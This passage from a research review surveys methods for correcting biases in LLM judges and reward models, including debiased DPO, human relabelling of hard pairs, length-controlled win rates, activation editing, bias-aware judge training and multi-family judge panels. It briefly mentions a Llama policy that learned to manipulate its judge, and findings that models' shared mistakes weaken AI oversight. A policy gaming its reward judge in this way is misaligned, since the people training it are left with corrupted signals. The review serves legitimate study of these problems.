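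| Task | Source of errors | Plain DPO, mixed labels (%) | Debiased DPO (%) | DPO, all true labels (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Random flips | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 77 |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 90 |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 92 |
| Dialogue | Qwen3 1.7B | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 60 |

These gains are large, but they came from correcting random label flips rather than systematic bias. The noisy signal already pointed in the right direction, and the correction restored its strength. In the film-review task, the "human" labels also came from GPT-4o-mini, so that test involved no human judgement. The summary and dialogue tests with random flips used real human labels for training, but GPT-4o-mini judged the results.

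The small Qwen model's errors are a more realistic test, since a weak judge's mistakes probably follow a pattern. With those errors, the correction closed only 60% of the gap. The experiment also compares two AIs from the same family, and the larger one both supplied the true labels and graded the results. These experiments don't yet show that the method removes a real judge's deviations from human preferences, although the mathematics doesn't depend on the errors being random.

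The comparison also lacks a policy trained only on the 20% of true labels, so it cannot show how much the corrected AI labels improved on the human labels alone.

Correcting the judge is harder when the policy writes new answers during training, as in PPO and GRPO. Xia and colleagues' other method, debiased identity preference optimisation, addresses this by recalculating the weights as the policy changes. But weights can only emphasise answers that people have already compared. The Llama policy that learned to manipulate its judge wrote answers unlike those in any ordinary sample, so reweighting older labels would not have exposed the judge's error. Correcting a judge throughout training requires new human labels on the policy's latest answers.

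### Choosing which pairs people label

Several other remedies use human labels differently or avoid them. Each leaves some kinds of error in place.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Sending hard pairs to people | A way to predict the judge's mistakes | Mistakes the judge makes confidently |
| Human-guided curation | Careful human labels over several rounds | Mistakes that people and LLMs share |
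| Length-controlled win rates | Long and short answers from every model | The training labels and all other biases |
| Removing a bias from a model's activations | Examples that isolate the bias | Biases with no simple internal pattern |
| Bias-aware judge training | A list of biases and examples of each | Biases missing from the list |
| Judges from several families | Access to several models | Mistakes the families share |

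Each human label corrects more errors, on average, when people label the hard pairs. Suppose a judge is wrong on 25% of 10,000 pairs and people can relabel 2,000 of them without making mistakes. If the developer picks those 2,000 at random, the error rate across all the labels falls to 20%. If the judge got half of the chosen pairs wrong, it falls to 15%.

The hard part is finding the judge's mistakes. A judge with a strong length bias may be most confident when one answer is much longer, so people who check only its least confident verdicts would miss its worst errors. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the judges' margins between the two possible verdicts predicted which verdicts were right worse than chance. A classifier trained on the judges' internal activations was much better at flagging likely mistakes, but it needed human labels from the same kind of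 pair.

Hard pairs are also unsuitable for the subtraction method, at least without reweighting. If the judge is wrong on half of them but on only a quarter of all pairs, treating them as a random sample would make its error rate look twice as high as it is. A developer who wants to do both needs a separate random sample.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built this kind of selection into a much larger project. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million to train reward models. About a million pairs went through eight rounds of work by people and LLMs:

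1. People carefully check a small set of pairs, which the team calls gold data.
2. A reward model trained on LLM labels tries to predict the gold labels.
3. For each gold pair, the software retrieves similar unchecked pairs. It takes eight if the reward model was wrong and fewer if it was confidently right.
4. Several LLMs label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs as examples, and the software combines their votes.

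Most of the human labels are therefore used to guide and test the LLMs rather than to train the reward model directly. The team used no further human labels for the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Instead, it used reward models from the earlier rounds to select which pairs to keep unchanged and which to send to LLMs for relabelling.

An 8B reward model trained on the result averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, against 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, which had 70B parameters. The method produces accurate reward models, but Fein and colleagues found that these Skywork models marked down correct answers for padding and scored confident mistakes above hedged ones. The human annotators could consult search engines and leading LLMs as long as they made the final decision themselves, so an error that the LLMs share could enter the gold data.

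### Correcting for length after the fact

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the best-known correction for a single bias, the length-controlled win rate that *AlpacaEval 2.0* reports. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The software then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted preferences. This raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

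The correction needs no new human labels, but it depends on having both long and short answers from each model. If a model always writes twice as much as its rival, the regression has to extrapolate how the judge would rate shorter answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this and may give poor estimates for such models. The correction also applies only to the final score, so the labels used in training keep their bias.

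A judge's verdicts alone may not be enough to estimate its bias. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer 73% of the time, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a score gap of one point. The longer answers may be one point better, or they may be no better and receive a one-point bonus for length. Any mix of the two fits the verdicts equally well. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that no number of comparisons can separate the two explanations when each answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length. They confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

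A correction based only on those verdicts therefore has to assume something about quality, usually that longer answers are no better on average. When this is true, the correction can help a lot. Xu, Zeng and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which elaborate wording was unrelated to accuracy, and asked judges to find the five fully correct ones. With the correction, Llama 3.1 8B found 82% of them instead of 50%, and four other cheap judges improved by at least 20 points. The strongest judges gained nothing because they had little of this bias to remove. When longer answers were better, the correction discounted real quality. It began to do harm once the correlation between quality and wording reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setting.

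A few trusted labels can show which case applies. The team's test switches the correction on only if it improves agreement with those labels. With ten or more labels, the test never wrongly switched the correction on in 6,000 trials, although the sample was small enough that the true rate of such errors could be as high as 6%. Another solution is to show the judge a short and an elaborate version of the same content. If the rewriting hasn't changed the quality, any preference between them must be about presentation.

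### Changing the judge itself

Other methods try to remove a bias from inside the model. Fein and colleagues gave a reward model pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, and averaged the difference in its internal activations between the two answers. The result is a direction that represents the feature, which they removed from the activations before the model calculated its score.

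The method worked for length, hedging and, in most cases, the position of an answer. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point. But the method could not reduce the models' agreement with mistaken users without also reducing their agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The preference for particular models' writing styles had no simple direction to remove.

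Shinoda and colleagues identified neurons in a reward model that tracked length, bold text and three other features, and replaced their activations with typical values. These were fewer than 2% of the model's neurons. When they trained Gemma on labels from the edited FsfairX model, its length-corrected win rate rose from 55.3% to 57.8%, but its answers were hardly any shorter. A plain length penalty raised the length-corrected win rate more, to 61.0%, but lowered the uncorrected win rate from 58.6% to 54.6%. GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge, so it is hard to say which model people would prefer.

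Removing a bias doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the length direction from their judges, agreement with human labels stayed the same. But a classifier they trained on the judges' activations, using 256 human labels, agreed with the human label on 68% of pairs across four benchmarks, compared with 60% for the judges' verdicts averaged over both answer orders. Nearly all the gain came from benchmarks where length strongly predicted the human label.

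They also trained small policies with DPO on the classifier's labels. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, one policy matched the human labels 79% of the time, compared with 46% after training on the judge's verdicts and 83% after training on human labels. Always choosing the shorter answer scores about 80% on those pairs, so the policy may have learned little more than to prefer shorter answers. On a less extreme benchmark, training on the same judge's verdicts produced a score of 91%, compared with 93% for the classifier's labels and 96% for human labels.

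Retraining the judge takes more resources but can target many biases at once. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 biases by adding a misleading cue, such as a fake citation or attractive formatting, and counting how many correct verdicts became wrong. They then had GPT-4o write wrong answers with these cues and trained judges to reject those answers.

| Judge built on Qwen2.5 7B | Correct verdicts that a cue reversed (%) | Accuracy without cues (%) | Accuracy with cues (%) |
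|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a verdict, before training | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 |
| Writes a verdict, bias-aware training | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Gives a score, ordinary training | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| Gives a score, bias-aware training | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |

The trained judges became much harder to mislead, with a small loss on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. But they were more accurate with the misleading cues than without them. In most of the tests the cue was on the worse answer, so the judges may have learned to treat citations or bold text as signs of a bad answer. A policy trained on such a judge would learn to avoid citations or bold text even where they help the reader. This would be the same overcorrection Fein and colleagues found with length, and a test that always puts the cue on the worse answer can't detect it.

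Better preference data also reduced bias without a list of biases to correct. Cues reversed 20.6% of the correct verdicts of an older Skywork reward model, but only 11.4% of its successor's. Both were built on the same Llama model, and the successor came from the human-guided project.

### Judges from several families

A panel of different judges should limit self-preference and preference leakage, since no single judge's favourites should dominate. The panel can also outvote random errors by individual judges, but not mistakes that most of them make.

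The evidence suggests that models share many mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, strengthened the trend. If that continues, a panel of more capable judges could make fewer errors but be less able to catch one another's.

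Later work shows the same pattern for particular biases. In tests by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, the cheap judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT families all favoured elaborate wording. Llama 3.1 8B gave it an estimated bonus of 1.78 points, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B 1.45 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 1.32. These estimates are more trustworthy than most because the team had made wording unrelated to quality. Averaging these three judges' scores would leave a bonus of about 1.5 points, enough for an elaborate answer to beat an equally accurate plain one more than 80% of the time.

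Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges, and all of them changed some correct verdicts when the worse answer had more attractive formatting, at rates from 12% to 62%. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a bias direction taken from one judge could shift another judge's scores, which suggests that different models represent these biases in related ways.

The size of a bias still varies a lot between judges, so choosing a good one can matter more than adding several weak ones. Agreement within a panel is also poor evidence that its members are right. When judges from different companies compared research ideas, they agreed with each other far more often than with people.
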